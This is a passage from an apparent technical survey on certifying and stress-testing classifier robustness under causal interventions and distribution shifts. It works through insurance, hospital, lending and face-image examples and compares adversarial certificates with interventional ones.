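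The small example has two players, one for X = 1 and one for X = 0. If both start at W = 1, the probability of a false positive is 0.2. The player for X = 1 raises it to 0.4 by switching to W = 0, and the other player can't raise it further by switching. The lower and upper bounds are equal, so the maximum probability is 0.4.

The search always ends, but it may miss a better intervention that requires changing several rows at once. The result is still a valid lower bound, and so is the best value found if the user stops early.

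Shortcuts that look reasonable can miss a failure. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an insurer offers low premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class and are either young with a budget car or older with a luxury car. The bad event is that a driver with a low premium has an accident, and the insurer wants its probability to stay below 0.1. Drivers may change whether they take the class and which car they buy. In the worst case, everyone takes the class, young drivers buy budget cars and older drivers buy luxury cars, which raises the probability to 0.126.

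One shortcut is to evaluate the change in each table separately and add the results. This gives 0.048 + 0.038 = 0.086, which is too low because the two changes reinforce each other. Another is to consider only interventions that fix a variable at the same value for everyone. If all drivers have luxury cars, only the older ones qualify for the low premium, and the probability is 0.0635. Under either shortcut, the rule would have passed even though it breaks the limit.

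### The car-insurance case

The main case study uses a larger insurance network. A company wants to predict whether the medical cost of a claim will exceed a thousand. It knows the driver's age, driving history and make of car, and it fits a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model that treats these inputs as independent given the outcome. The company worries most about false negatives, where the classifier predicts that a claim will be cheap and it turns out to be expensive.

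Drivers have reasons to adapt, and may hide an accident, choose a different car, or change how much protective cushioning the car has. Wang and colleagues model these actions as structural interventions because drivers know things that the original graph does not connect to these choices. For example, a driver who picks a new car can take their own age and mileage into account.

The table gives the guaranteed upper bounds for each combination of changes. The first row is the ordinary probability with no intervention.

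| What drivers can change | False negatives | Expensive claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Make of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and make | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Make and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The false-negative figures are joint probabilities, so they are shares of all cases, not just the expensive ones. Before any intervention, 7.2% of cases are expensive, and the classifier misses about a third of these, or 2.5% of all cases.

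One classifier predicts a cheap claim whenever the driving history is "None", regardless of the other inputs. If every driver arranges for that entry, the classifier misses every expensive case. The share of expensive cases stays at 7.2% because driving history has no causal effect on medical costs in this network. An analysis of input perturbations could find this weakness if its perturbation set allowed changes to driving history.

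Cushioning, by contrast, is not one of the classifier's inputs, and changing it does not affect any of them, so the predictions stay the same. But with less cushioning, the same drivers suffer worse injuries, and more of the claims that the classifier predicts to be cheap turn out to be expensive. False negatives can rise from 2.5% to as much as 6.1%.

No analysis of input perturbations could reveal this failure, because such an analysis alters each input x but takes its inputs and labels from the original population. Changing the cushioning doesn't affect the distribution of x, but it changes how often each x goes with an expensive claim. For example, a classifier that always predicts "cheap" has a certified accuracy of 92.8% at every ε, because its prediction never changes. If the cushioning may change, the guaranteed accuracy in the table is only 87.1%.

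The company could use the bounds to decide which weakness to fix first. Retraining the classifier so that an empty driving history no longer determines the prediction would deal with the first weakness. It would do little about the second unless the company also collected information on cushioning.

### How tight the bounds are and what they cost

The true worst case lies between the lower and upper bounds, so neither bound can be off by more than the gap between them. In the main experiments, which bound false negatives on three networks, the gap ranges from 0 to 0.0158. For example, when drivers can change both make and cushioning, the search found an intervention that produces 11.8% false negatives, so the true worst case is between 11.8% and the 13.0% in the table. The gap is widest for an intervention set that covers six variables of the insurance network, including risk aversion and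 mileage. For that set, the worst-case false-negative probability is between 32.8% and 34.3%, compared with 2.5% before the intervention.

On hepar2, a 70-variable network about liver disease, the two bounds for false negatives are equal at the reported precision. For one intervention set on that network, the two bounds for false positives are also equal, and false positives rise from 23.6% to 90.4%.

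The fuller results in the paper's appendix are slightly less clear-cut. On the child network, the worst-case probability of a false positive lies between 0.276 and 0.307, a gap of 0.031. On andes, the largest network, the gaps are smaller but large relative to the error itself. The lower bound on false negatives is 0.0014, the same as with no intervention, while the upper bound is 0.0025 for one set and 0.0027 for another. The interventions there could therefore do no harm or nearly double the error.

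Compiling the circuit takes most of the time. The next table shows the circuit's size, measured in connections, with and without the causal ordering that the upper bound needs.

| Network | Classifier inputs | Size without ordering | Size with ordering | Time without and with ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | 3 | 167,121 | 794,267 | 0.5 s and 4 s |
| child | 8 | 234,914 | 1,004,786 | 0.7 s and 1 s |
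| win95pts | 16 | 1,210,072 | 52,266,950 | 3 s and 77 s |
| hepar2 | 12 | 8,096,874 | 123,108,407 | 49 s and 73 s |
| andes | 12 | 24,787,127 | 60,865,146 | 272 s and 778 s |

The causal ordering makes the circuits about 2 to 43 times larger. For the andes network, the full ordering required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues imposed it only on the variables they planned to change. The method supports fewer intervention sets there, and the bounds tend to be looser.

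After compilation, each bound takes a few seconds at most. The six-variable insurance set contains about 10³⁶ deterministic interventions, too many to try one by one. Sensitivity analysis, an earlier exact technique, would need about ten million passes through a circuit. The upper-bound algorithm needs one pass through a circuit about five times larger, so it is roughly a million times faster.

### What the method requires

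Every variable must be discrete, so continuous variables such as age, blood pressure and income must first be binned. The certificate cannot account for shifts within a bin.

The classifier must also have an exact encoding as a logical circuit. Such encodings exist for Bayesian network classifiers, random forests and binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The experiments used only naive Bayes and other Bayesian network classifiers with 3 to 16 inputs. Smoothing and Lipschitz methods can certify far larger image networks, some with billions of parameters.

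The most demanding requirement is the causal model. The bound is proved for the network the user supplies, and it holds for the real population only if the graph and the unchanged tables are right. Wijk and colleagues call the need for exact tables a limiting factor, because entries estimated from data are known only up to some error.

The 2021 method also treats each table as either fixed or completely free, which is often too crude. In the simplified hospital example, a free testing policy gives a worst-case error of 100%. A user cannot specify that the hospital tests between 10% and 50% of healthy patients.

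Wijk and colleagues remove this restriction by letting each table row range over an interval or another set of allowed values. Where the circuit branches on a changeable variable, their algorithm picks the most damaging weights within the allowed range. In the hospital example it would return an error of 0.46, which matches the worst-case accuracy of 0.54 calculated earlier. Intervals can also represent statistical uncertainty, so a table entry estimated as 0.6 with a margin of 0.2 becomes the interval from 0.4 to 0.8.

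One worked example concerns a disease with three strains, one of which is severe and affects at most 10% of patients. Among patients with the severe strain, half test positive and between 40% and 80% show symptoms. A hospital treats a patient only when the test result and the symptoms agree, and the bad event is that a patient with the severe strain goes untreated. The algorithm returns an upper bound of 7% on the probability of this event. It gets this bound by using two different symptom rates for severe patients: 40% for those who test positive and 80% for those who test negative. But in the model, symptoms and test results are independent among patients with the same strain, so both groups must have the same symptom rate. Test and symptoms then disagree in exactly half of severe cases, whatever the rate is, so the true maximum is 5%. A circuit that branches on symptoms before test results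 also gives 5%.

On a benchmark of small and medium networks, the upper bounds were usually much closer than that. They exceeded the exact answer by an average of 0.0018 on the 768 queries where one was available, and each took about 2 milliseconds to compute after compilation. On another 192 queries, the exact method ran out of memory, and the new method was the only one tested that gave any guarantee. On hepar2, with a classifier attached, the upper bound took 4 seconds to compute after almost five minutes of compilation. The lower bound was 0.092 below the upper bound, so interval uncertainty can leave a much wider gap than the near-zero ones Wang and colleagues found on the same network.

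### Certified intervals for a new population

Work on transportability approaches the problem from causal inference, by studying whether a causal conclusion from one population, the source, holds in another, the target. Suppose a study in city hospitals measures the average effect of a respiratory therapy, and doctors want to use the therapy in a rural region with different ages and air quality. The classical theory assumes that the two populations share a causal graph and differ only in known mechanisms. Under these assumptions, one can either derive a formula for the effect in the target or prove that no formula exists.

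That leaves two situations without a number for the effect. In the first, an unmeasured factor such as socioeconomic status influences both who gets the therapy and who recovers, so there may be no formula. In the second, nobody has collected data in the target yet, so there is nothing to put into the formula. For both situations, *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) computes an interval that contains the true effect for every target within a stated distance of the source.

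Their algorithm is for linear models with continuous variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term, so the vector of all variables satisfies x = Bx + u, where B holds the weights and u the noise. Solving for x gives

> x = Au, with A = (I − B)⁻¹.

B describes direct effects, and A describes total effects along all paths through the graph. A target's mechanisms may differ, which changes B to B + Δ and A to some A′. Its environment may differ, which changes the noise from u to u + θ. The user limits the sizes of Δ and θ and states which rows of B may change. To study a treatment, one cuts the arrows into the treated variable, fixes its value and uses the corresponding A.

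A transport map T turns source outcomes into predictions for the target. For one source sample, the difference between the true target outcome and the prediction separates into three parts:

> A′(u + θ) − TAu = (A − TA)u + (A′ − A)u + A′θ.

The total error has three parts. The transport term is the amount by which the map moves the source outcome, and the other two are the mechanism term and the environment term. Adding the bounds on all three gives a bound on the total error, and this bound determines how wide the interval around the predicted effect must be.

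A small change in a mechanism can grow as it passes through the graph. Suppose one unit of a drug raises its level in the blood by 2, and each unit in the blood raises a recovery score by 3, for a total effect of 6. If the first weight may differ by up to 0.3 in the target, the effect may differ by up to 0.9. If the average noise is zero in the source, and the average noise in the recovery score may also shift by up to 0.5 in the target, the mean score after one unit of the drug lies between 4.6 and 7.4. The transport term is zero in this example because T does not change the source outcomes.

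For larger graphs, Felekis and colleagues bound the growth in general. Let γ be the largest possible size of AΔ, measured by a matrix norm. If γ is below 1, then

> size of (A′ − A) ≤ (size of A)² × (largest size of Δ)/(1 − γ).

The bound rises steeply as γ approaches 1. A looser bound with a finite number of terms holds for any γ, because a graph without cycles has no infinitely long paths.

Two opposing optimisers produce the map T. One adjusts T to reduce the error, and the other searches within the limits for the mechanism and environment changes that make the error largest. This resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary picks a whole target population rather than an altered input.

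Felekis and colleagues tested the intervals on synthetic models and one ecological dataset. The intervals contained the true effect once the limits were wide enough to cover the actual shift, but some of the general intervals were too wide to be informative. When the user also specified the direction and size of the expected shift, the intervals were several times narrower and informative where the general ones were not, but this precision depends on the user being right about the shift.

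These intervals concern quantities such as the average effect of a therapy, whereas IntRob concerns how often a classifier fails. The linear method handles continuous variables, which the circuit method cannot, but it lacks the arbitrary tables that let a Bayesian network represent any relationship between discrete variables. Both methods start from a causal model of the source population, and the user has to trust that model.

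## When one kind of certificate implies the other

An input certificate implies a bound over a shifted population under two conditions. When one of them fails, the adversarial and interventional criteria can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. The two kinds of certificate are therefore not interchangeable, although some researchers treat input perturbations and causal interventions as a single subject because an attack on a photograph can be described as an intervention on the image.

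### Perturbations as interventions

In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) try to unify several meanings of robustness in computer vision. They start from a causal model of how an image arises, with variables for the objects, the surroundings and the camera. In this model, a distribution shift changes how these variables are distributed, and an adversarial attack is the intervention do(X = X′), which sets the image X to an altered image X′ regardless of its usual causes.

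*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) uses a causal graph to define which attacks are valid. It divides the causes of an input into the label Y, the variables M that someone could manipulate artificially, and the remaining causes Z. For a handwritten digit, Y is the number, M includes rotation and position, and Z includes the writer's style. A valid attack changes M and leaves Y, Z and their causes unchanged. Standard adversarial attacks count as one kind of intervention on M.

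The graph therefore shows when we can safely judge an altered input by its original label. In the earlier example of the income-tested benefit, income is a cause of the label, so changing it is not a valid attack.

The definition does not specify how the attacker chooses the perturbation. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) adds the perturbation to the graph as a separate variable. Its direct causes are the input, the label and the parameters of the network under attack, because a well-informed attacker uses all three. Removing the parameters gives attacks made without access to the network. Removing the input gives universal attacks, which use one perturbation for every input.

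Worst-case accuracy can depend greatly on whether every reading gets the same error or each gets its own. Suppose a sensor reads +0.5 for positive cases and −0.5 for negative ones, both equally common, and a classifier returns the sign of the reading. If a calibration fault adds the same error, of at most 1 in either direction, to every reading, the worst-case accuracy is 50%, because a large upward error causes mistakes only on negative cases and a large downward error only on positive ones. An attacker who can choose a different error for each reading, up to the same limit, can reduce accuracy to 0%. Both changes are interventions on the sensor, so a user can't tell from the word "intervention" which certificate applies.

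### The implication and its proof

Let P be the original population and P′ the shifted one. Suppose one can pair examples (x, y) from P with examples (x′, y′) from P′ so that in every pair

- the labels match, y′ = y, and
- the inputs x and x′ are at most ε apart.

(Formally, a pairing is a joint distribution whose two marginals are P and P′.) Then

> accuracy of f on P′ ≥ R_adv(f, ε).

To prove this, we draw a pair at random. If f outputs y everywhere within distance ε of x, then it outputs y at x′, which is correct because y′ = y. The probability that f outputs y everywhere within that distance is R_adv(f, ε), so f is correct at x′ with at least that probability. A valid certified accuracy is a lower bound on R_adv, so it is also a lower bound on accuracy after the shift, apart from the sampling error of a finite test set.

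For example, the network with the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 reaches 40.39%. Suppose a new camera photographs the same scenes and changes no colour value by more than 8/255. The network's accuracy on the new photographs cannot fall below about 40%, even if the camera distorts every photograph differently.

No better bound is possible from these two conditions alone. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general result and credits the discrete case to Gao and colleagues (2017). If each input can move by at most r, the worst average loss over all the populations that can result equals the average, over the original inputs, of the worst loss within distance r. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality. With labels held fixed, this equality means that R_int equals R_adv when the intervention set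 contains every population that meets the two conditions.

The adversarial criterion is therefore an interventional criterion whose intervention set lets every input move separately. For a smaller set, such as the calibration faults, R_int can be higher than R_adv but never lower, so an adversarial certificate usually implies an interventional one but not the reverse. A bound of 50% over all calibration faults is correct, but it does not certify a single reading against an attacker.

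Many causal interventions violate one of the conditions. When a hospital starts testing more patients, a recorded 0 becomes a 1, and this change of 1 is far outside a radius of 0.3. In the insurance case, reducing a car's cushioning changes the labels but not the inputs.

### How the ranking reverses

An example with two features shows how much the verdicts can differ. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature C is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature S is 3 or −3, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. C could be a faint shadow on a scan, and S a bright sticker that technicians usually put on the scans of sick patients. The label causes both features, and neither feature affects the other.

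One classifier returns the sign of S and another returns the sign of C. The table gives their worst-case accuracy under four sets of changes.

| Allowed changes | sign(S) | sign(C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| Each feature of each input moves by up to 1 | 95% | 0% |
| The match rate of S falls to as low as 80% | 80% | 100% |
| The mechanism of S changes freely | 0% | 100% |

The second row uses the adversarial criterion at ℓ∞ radius 1. An attacker can lower S from 3 only to 2, or raise it from −3 only to −2, so its sign can't change. C can move from 0.5 to −0.5, so the attacker can always flip its sign. In the last two rows, technicians change how they use the stickers, while the shadow stays the same. With no limit on the change, they could put a sticker on every healthy patient's scan and on no sick patient's.

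The 95% certificate for sign(S) is correct, but it does not carry over to the new populations. That would require pairing original inputs with new ones so that the labels match in every pair and no input moves by more than 1, which is impossible. In the population with a match rate of 80%, for example, if the labels match in every pair, C matches too, because it is always half the label. At least 15% of the pairs must then differ in S, and each of those moves by 6. Pairing C = 0.5, S = 3 with C = −0.5, S = 3 keeps every move within 1, but those two inputs have opposite labels.

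Every classifier with the best possible score in the second row scores 0% in the last. The inputs (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3) are 1 apart and have opposite labels, so no classifier can be certified on both at radius 1. The same is true of (0.5, −3) and (−0.5, −3). The best possible certified accuracy is therefore 95%, which requires certifying the more common input in each pair. Such a classifier must output "positive" at (−0.5, 3) and "negative" at (0.5, −3). If the technicians reverse their habit completely, these are the only inputs left, and both outputs are wrong. Experiments on trained models, discussed later, show the same conflict.

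A larger radius doesn't solve the problem either. Covering a flip of S requires ε = 6, and a ball that large around any positive input also contains negative inputs. No classifier could then have a certified accuracy above 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

Changing the shape of the perturbation set works better. If S may take any value while C stays fixed, the adversarial criterion gives 0% for sign(S) and 100% for sign(C), matching the last row of the table. The same agreement holds whenever an intervention can make one feature depend in any way on the label and all the other inputs, and that feature affects neither the label nor the other inputs. The worst intervention then sets the feature to a value that causes a mistake whenever such a value exists. So R_int equals the share of cases in which the classifier is right at every value of that feature, which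 is an adversarial criterion with a different perturbation set. For such interventions, a certificate under either criterion is also one under the other.

The 80% row has no such equivalent. If a perturbation set applies to every input alike, it allows either every S to flip or none, so sign(S) scores either 0% or 95%. Getting 80% requires limiting how many inputs change as well as how far each one moves.

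### When only a few inputs move far

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove a version of the implication that tolerates some large moves. One use they have in mind is a device designed on data from a simulator and then used in the real world. In the present terms, pair the two populations with matching labels and choose any radius r. Then

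> error after the shift ≤ (1 − R_adv(f, r)) + share of pairs more than r apart.

The proof splits the mistakes on the shifted population by whether x′ is within r of x. If it is and f gets x′ wrong, f is not robust at x, so the first term counts the mistake. The second term counts all pairs farther apart than r, whether or not f is wrong. For sign(S) at r = 1, with the match rate at 80%, the bound is 5% + 15% = 20%, which equals the true error.

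A user who knows only the average distance between paired examples can still bound the share of pairs more than r apart. That share can't exceed the average distance divided by r, because otherwise those pairs alone would push the average higher. In the example, 15% of inputs move by 6, so the average is 0.9. Since sign(S) keeps its certificates at any radius below 3, r just under 3 gives the tightest bound, about 5% + 30% = 35%. This is valid but well above the true 20%.

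Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an average-distance bound that doesn't involve choosing a radius:

> loss after the shift ≤ loss before the shift + sensitivity × average distance moved.

The sensitivity is the most that the loss can change when the input moves by one unit. It is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's scores, which Lipschitz methods for certifying single inputs provide, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For example, a classifier with the score 2x + b and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y × score) has a sensitivity of 2, because the score changes by 2 per unit of x and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of score. If inputs move by 0.05 on average, the average loss rises by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so if the average loss was 0.12 before the shift, the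 error rate afterwards is at most 22%.

Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs may change but the label probabilities for each input do not. They measure the distance between the two input distributions without using labels. These assumptions are too weak for the bound, because the proof compares the loss at two inputs, x and x′, but uses the label probabilities at x for both.

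The two-feature example is a counterexample. When the match rate of S falls from 95% to 80%, covariate shift holds exactly, because C still determines the label. Let the score be S/3 and the loss (1 − y × score)/2, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. The sensitivity is 1/6. If we ignore the labels, the smallest average move that turns the old inputs into the new ones is 0.15, which comes from flipping C in 15% of cases. The formula then gives a loss of at most 0.05 + 0.15/6 = 0.075, but the true loss is 0.20.

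The bound is correct if each input keeps its label when it moves, as in the paper's own one-dimensional example. Under this condition, S must move by 6 in 15% of cases in the two-feature example, so the average distance is 0.9. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.9/6 = 0.20, which is exact.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem by defining the distance between two examples as infinite if their labels differ. They also avoid computing the network's Lipschitz constant, which can be enormous. Their classifier adds random noise to each input and predicts from that single noisy copy. If an input moves by a distance d, its chance of a correct prediction changes by at most ψ(d), a bound on how far the two noise distributions fail to overlap. The curve ψ bends downwards, so the average of ψ over all pairs is at most ψ of the average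 distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an average ℓ2 distance of ε,

> drop in accuracy ≤ erf(ε/(2√2 σ)),

where erf is the standard error function. With σ = 0.5 and an average move of 0.05, accuracy falls by at most 4 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues also measure the distance by how strongly a transformation rescales an image's colours, so a visible colour shift that changes thousands of pixels can still be small. They used 100,000 samples to certify a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy over a whole population, at 99.9% confidence, in about 25 seconds. With noise that picks one colour channel at random, the guaranteed accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

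For the same ε, robustness is harder to certify when only the attacker's average move is limited than when every move is. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves that the worst-case loss is at least as high under the average limit. If every input moves by at most ε, the average does too, but an average limit also lets an attacker leave difficult inputs alone and move vulnerable ones by more than ε.

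### Changes that propagate to their effects

Ordinary perturbation sets let each feature change independently. In real data, changing one feature often changes others, and work on algorithmic recourse has produced a criterion that accounts for this. Recourse means telling someone whom a classifier has rejected what they could do to be accepted. For example, a bank might promise a rejected applicant a loan if they save a certain amount more. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, want such advice to keep working if the applicant's circumstances turn out slightly different. They show that, under mild conditions, the advice that requires the least effort is never robust in this way, because it moves the person only to the decision boundary.

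Their neighbourhood of a person x contains everyone whom x could become through small changes to the causal equations:

> B(x) = {CF(x, Δ) : size of Δ ≤ ε}.

To compute the counterfactual CF(x, Δ), one first works out the background factors that produced x, then adds Δ to the equations and recalculates every feature in causal order. The neighbourhood combines the two criteria because an adversary can choose a different Δ for each person, but the causal model determines the consequences.

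Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the example of income and savings, with savings equal to income plus other factors. Consider an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 5, so the other factors contribute 2. If income rises by 1 to 4, savings also rise by 1 to 6. The applicant has moved an ℓ2 distance of 1.41, although the initial change had size 1, so (4, 6) is in the propagated neighbourhood at ε = 1 but outside the ordinary ball. If income instead rises by 0.7 and savings fall by 0.7, the new point is in the ordinary ball but outside the propagated neighbourhood. In the causal model, savings would have risen with income, so reaching this point requires a separate cut of 1.4 to savings, and the full change has size 1.57. The earlier workshop version of the paper concludes that the ordinary ball both misses plausible changes and guards against implausible ones.

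Switching neighbourhoods can reverse which of two lending rules is certified robust. Suppose one rule approves applicants whose income and savings total at least 6, and another approves those whose savings exceed their income by at least 0.9. An applicant passes the sum rule by 2 and the difference rule by 1.1. In the ordinary ball of radius 1, the sum and the difference can each fall by up to 1.41, so only the sum rule is certain to keep approving the applicant. When changes propagate, a drop in income reduces savings by the same amount, so the sum can fall by up to 2.24. The difference can fall by at most 1, because changes in income no longer affect it, so only the difference rule is certain to keep approving.

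Existing algorithms can certify against the propagated neighbourhood if the causal equations are known, by treating Δ as the input and placing the equations in front of the classifier. Linear equations add one linear layer, which the methods for ordinary perturbations can already handle.

Propagation also changes what counts as a small perturbation. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, consider a model in which each unit of education adds two units of income. They call two people similar if their education and income differ by less than 0.1 in total. Raising someone's education by 0.05 raises their income by 0.10. The total change is 0.15, so the person no longer counts as similar to their former self. If education had no effect on income, the same change would stay within the limit.

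*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a population version in which the causal equations stay fixed and only the distributions of the background factors vary. The resulting set of populations is narrower than an ordinary distance ball. For example, it excludes a population in which savings fall as income rises. It also excludes any change to the equations, such as savings rising only half as fast as income, so a certificate for this set does not replace one for changed mechanisms.

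Propagation does not remove the reversal in the two-feature example either. C and S do not affect each other, so the propagated neighbourhood is the ordinary ball, and the scores at radius 1 are still 95% for sign(S) and 0% for sign(C). sign(S) fails when the way the label produces S changes across the population, and small changes to one person's features do not capture that change.

The propagated criterion also depends on having the right graph, which often can't be determined from data. Suppose income and the other factors behind savings are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A model in which savings influence income, with income equal to half of savings plus noise, then fits the data exactly as well as the original model. Under this new model, the sum can fall by up to 1.80 and the difference by up to 1.12. The sum rule is now certain to keep approving the applicant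 and the difference rule is not, which is the opposite of the result under the original graph.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues study this problem for recourse in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026). In their mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The advice that is easiest to follow under each graph fails under the other, while slightly harder advice that sets both savings and debt works under both. They propose looking for advice that works under every graph compatible with the data, and a looser version that lets the advice fail under some of those graphs. In a simulated test with 20 variables and 1,000 people, the strict version found advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them under the true model. The looser version found advice for 436, but it worked for only 184.

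## What simulated interventions reveal

Proving a bound over causal interventions requires a causal model of the whole system, and users rarely have one they fully trust. A robustness test can work with less, because it only estimates the damage from particular changes. Thams and colleagues search a bounded set of changes for the most damaging one. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, increase a single change until the classifier's performance becomes unacceptable.

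### Shifts measured in log-odds

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Thams and colleagues change a mechanism by adding a number to its log-odds. In the hospital example, the policy for ordering tests might shift by different amounts for healthy and sick patients:

> new log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ₀ for a healthy patient, or + δ₁ for a sick one.

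In the simplified hospital used earlier, doctors test 10% of healthy patients, a log-odds of −2.2. A shift of δ₀ = 1 raises the rate to 23%, and δ₀ = 2.2 raises it to 50%.

Shifting the log-odds, rather than adding to the probabilities directly, always keeps the result between 0 and 1 and makes equal shifts easier to compare across common and rare events. Raising a probability from 0.6 to 0.7 may be realistic, but adding the same 0.1 to a probability of 0.0001 makes a very rare event a thousand times more common. The log-odds shift that raises 0.6 to 0.7 raises 0.0001 to only 0.00016. A user who finds log-odds unintuitive can start from the overall testing rate instead, because under a uniform shift each achievable rate corresponds to exactly one value of δ.

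The user has to model only the mechanisms that shift. A sample of ordinary data is enough for the rest of the system. The method also handles some continuous variables, such as a normally distributed age whose mean shifts.

### Estimating the damage from existing data

Reweighting records collected under the old policy can make them resemble records collected under the new one. Suppose the simplified hospital has 1,000 records, 900 from healthy patients and 100 from sick ones, and the classifier diagnoses the disease whenever a patient has a test order. It is wrong about the 90 healthy patients with an order and the 10 sick patients without one, an error rate of 10%.

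If doctors start testing half of all healthy patients, tested healthy patients become five times as common, so each of their records gets a weight of 5. Untested healthy patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and sick patients keep a weight of 1. The weighted error is (90 × 5 + 10)/1,000 = 46%, which matches the earlier figure from the causal model. This reweighting is called importance sampling.

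Reweighting has two weaknesses. When a shift makes a rare kind of record common, a few records with huge weights dominate the estimate. With many shift parameters, the weighted error can have many separate peaks, so finding the highest one is generally intractable.

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error near the current policy with a quadratic curve:

> error after shift δ ≈ current error + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ².

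Both coefficients come from the existing data. The slope, for instance, depends on how strongly mistakes go together with test orders among patients who are otherwise alike in the causes of an order. For the simplified hospital, the formula becomes

> error ≈ 0.10 + 0.081δ₀ + 0.032δ₀².

At δ₀ = 1 this gives 21%, compared with a true error of 22%, and at δ₀ = 2.2 it gives 43%, compared with 46%. At δ₀ = 5 it gives more than 130%, which is impossible, while the true error is 86%.

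With several parameters, δ becomes a list of shifts, and the user limits its size, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, to λ. Maximising a quadratic under this limit is a well-studied problem, and specialised algorithms solve it quickly even when the quadratic has several peaks. Thams and colleagues also prove a bound on the approximation error for a simple shift in one variable. The bound grows with the square of the shift's size and depends on how the loss behaves in the shifted populations, which the user has not observed, so in practice the method estimates the worst case.

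### The image-classification experiment

To check such estimates, one needs to know the true accuracy after a shift. Thams and colleagues arranged this by generating their own photographs. They trained a generative model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, so that it could draw a face with any combination of nine attributes, including age, gender, baldness, glasses and lipstick. A causal graph determined how often the attributes occurred together. They then trained an image classifier to predict gender from 12,000 generated faces. (They do not endorse the task, but it is common in research on bias.)

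The shifts could change every attribute except gender, with a separate parameter for each combination of the attribute's causes, giving 31 parameters in total. The main experiment limited the size of the shift to λ = 2. A shift of this size would raise a probability from 50% to 88% if it changed only one parameter, but would raise each probability from 50% to only 59% if it changed all 31 equally.

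The classifier was 91.2% accurate before any shift. Across 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered the classifier's true accuracy to 87.4% on average, while a search using importance sampling lowered it to 88.9%. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance sampling.

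In a typical run, the damaging shift made baldness more common among older women, from 4.7% to 10.9%, and less common among men. It also made lipstick less common among women. The classifier evidently used baldness and lipstick as clues to gender. This shift did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

Larger bounds made the estimates less reliable. The table compares each method's estimate with the true accuracy under the shift it found.

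| Bound λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic search: estimate | Importance sampling: true accuracy | Importance sampling: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The importance-sampling search tended to pick shifts whose weighted estimates happened to be far too pessimistic. Importance sampling was much better at evaluating a shift chosen by the quadratic method. At λ = 10, it estimated accuracy under that shift at 62.5%, close to the true 64.8%. Using the quadratic curve to find a shift and importance sampling to evaluate it gave the most reliable figures at every bound.

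The last row also shows why such a search proves nothing about the worst case. The quadratic method found a shift that reduced accuracy to 64.8%, but the other search found one that reduced it to 59.6%, and there may be worse ones. The quadratic estimate is not always conservative either. It overestimated the damage here but underestimated the loss in a separate simulation with nonlinear relationships.

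The experiment covers changes in how attributes occur together, but not changes in how a face with given attributes looks in a photograph, such as those a new camera would cause.

### When the worst case is implausible

Thams and colleagues use another simulated hospital to show how much the allowed set matters. Half of its patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model treats a missing test as a sign of health. It diagnoses tested patients with the disease unless their result is quite low. It is right 75% of the time.

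In the unlimited worst case, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The model then classifies every sick patient as healthy and about 69% of healthy patients as sick, so its accuracy falls to 16%. No hospital would adopt this policy, which is the worst case because it exactly reverses the correlation the model relies on.

Thams and colleagues narrow the set in two further rounds. First, they limit how much the shift for sick patients can differ from the shift for healthy ones. The worst policy is then to test nobody, which is still implausible and gives 50% accuracy. Next, they require the same log-odds shift for everyone and let the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30%. The worst-case accuracy is then 69%, not far below the original 75%.

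The same model thus has a worst-case accuracy of 16%, 50% or 69%, depending on which policies count as plausible. Thams and colleagues suggest showing domain experts each worst case and the resulting accuracy, then narrowing the set of plausible policies if the experts find the case unrealistic. This is sensible, but it lets a developer keep excluding inconvenient cases until the score looks good. A worst-case score is hard to interpret unless the developer reports which cases were excluded and why. Thams and colleagues warn that a set that leaves out important real changes gives false confidence.

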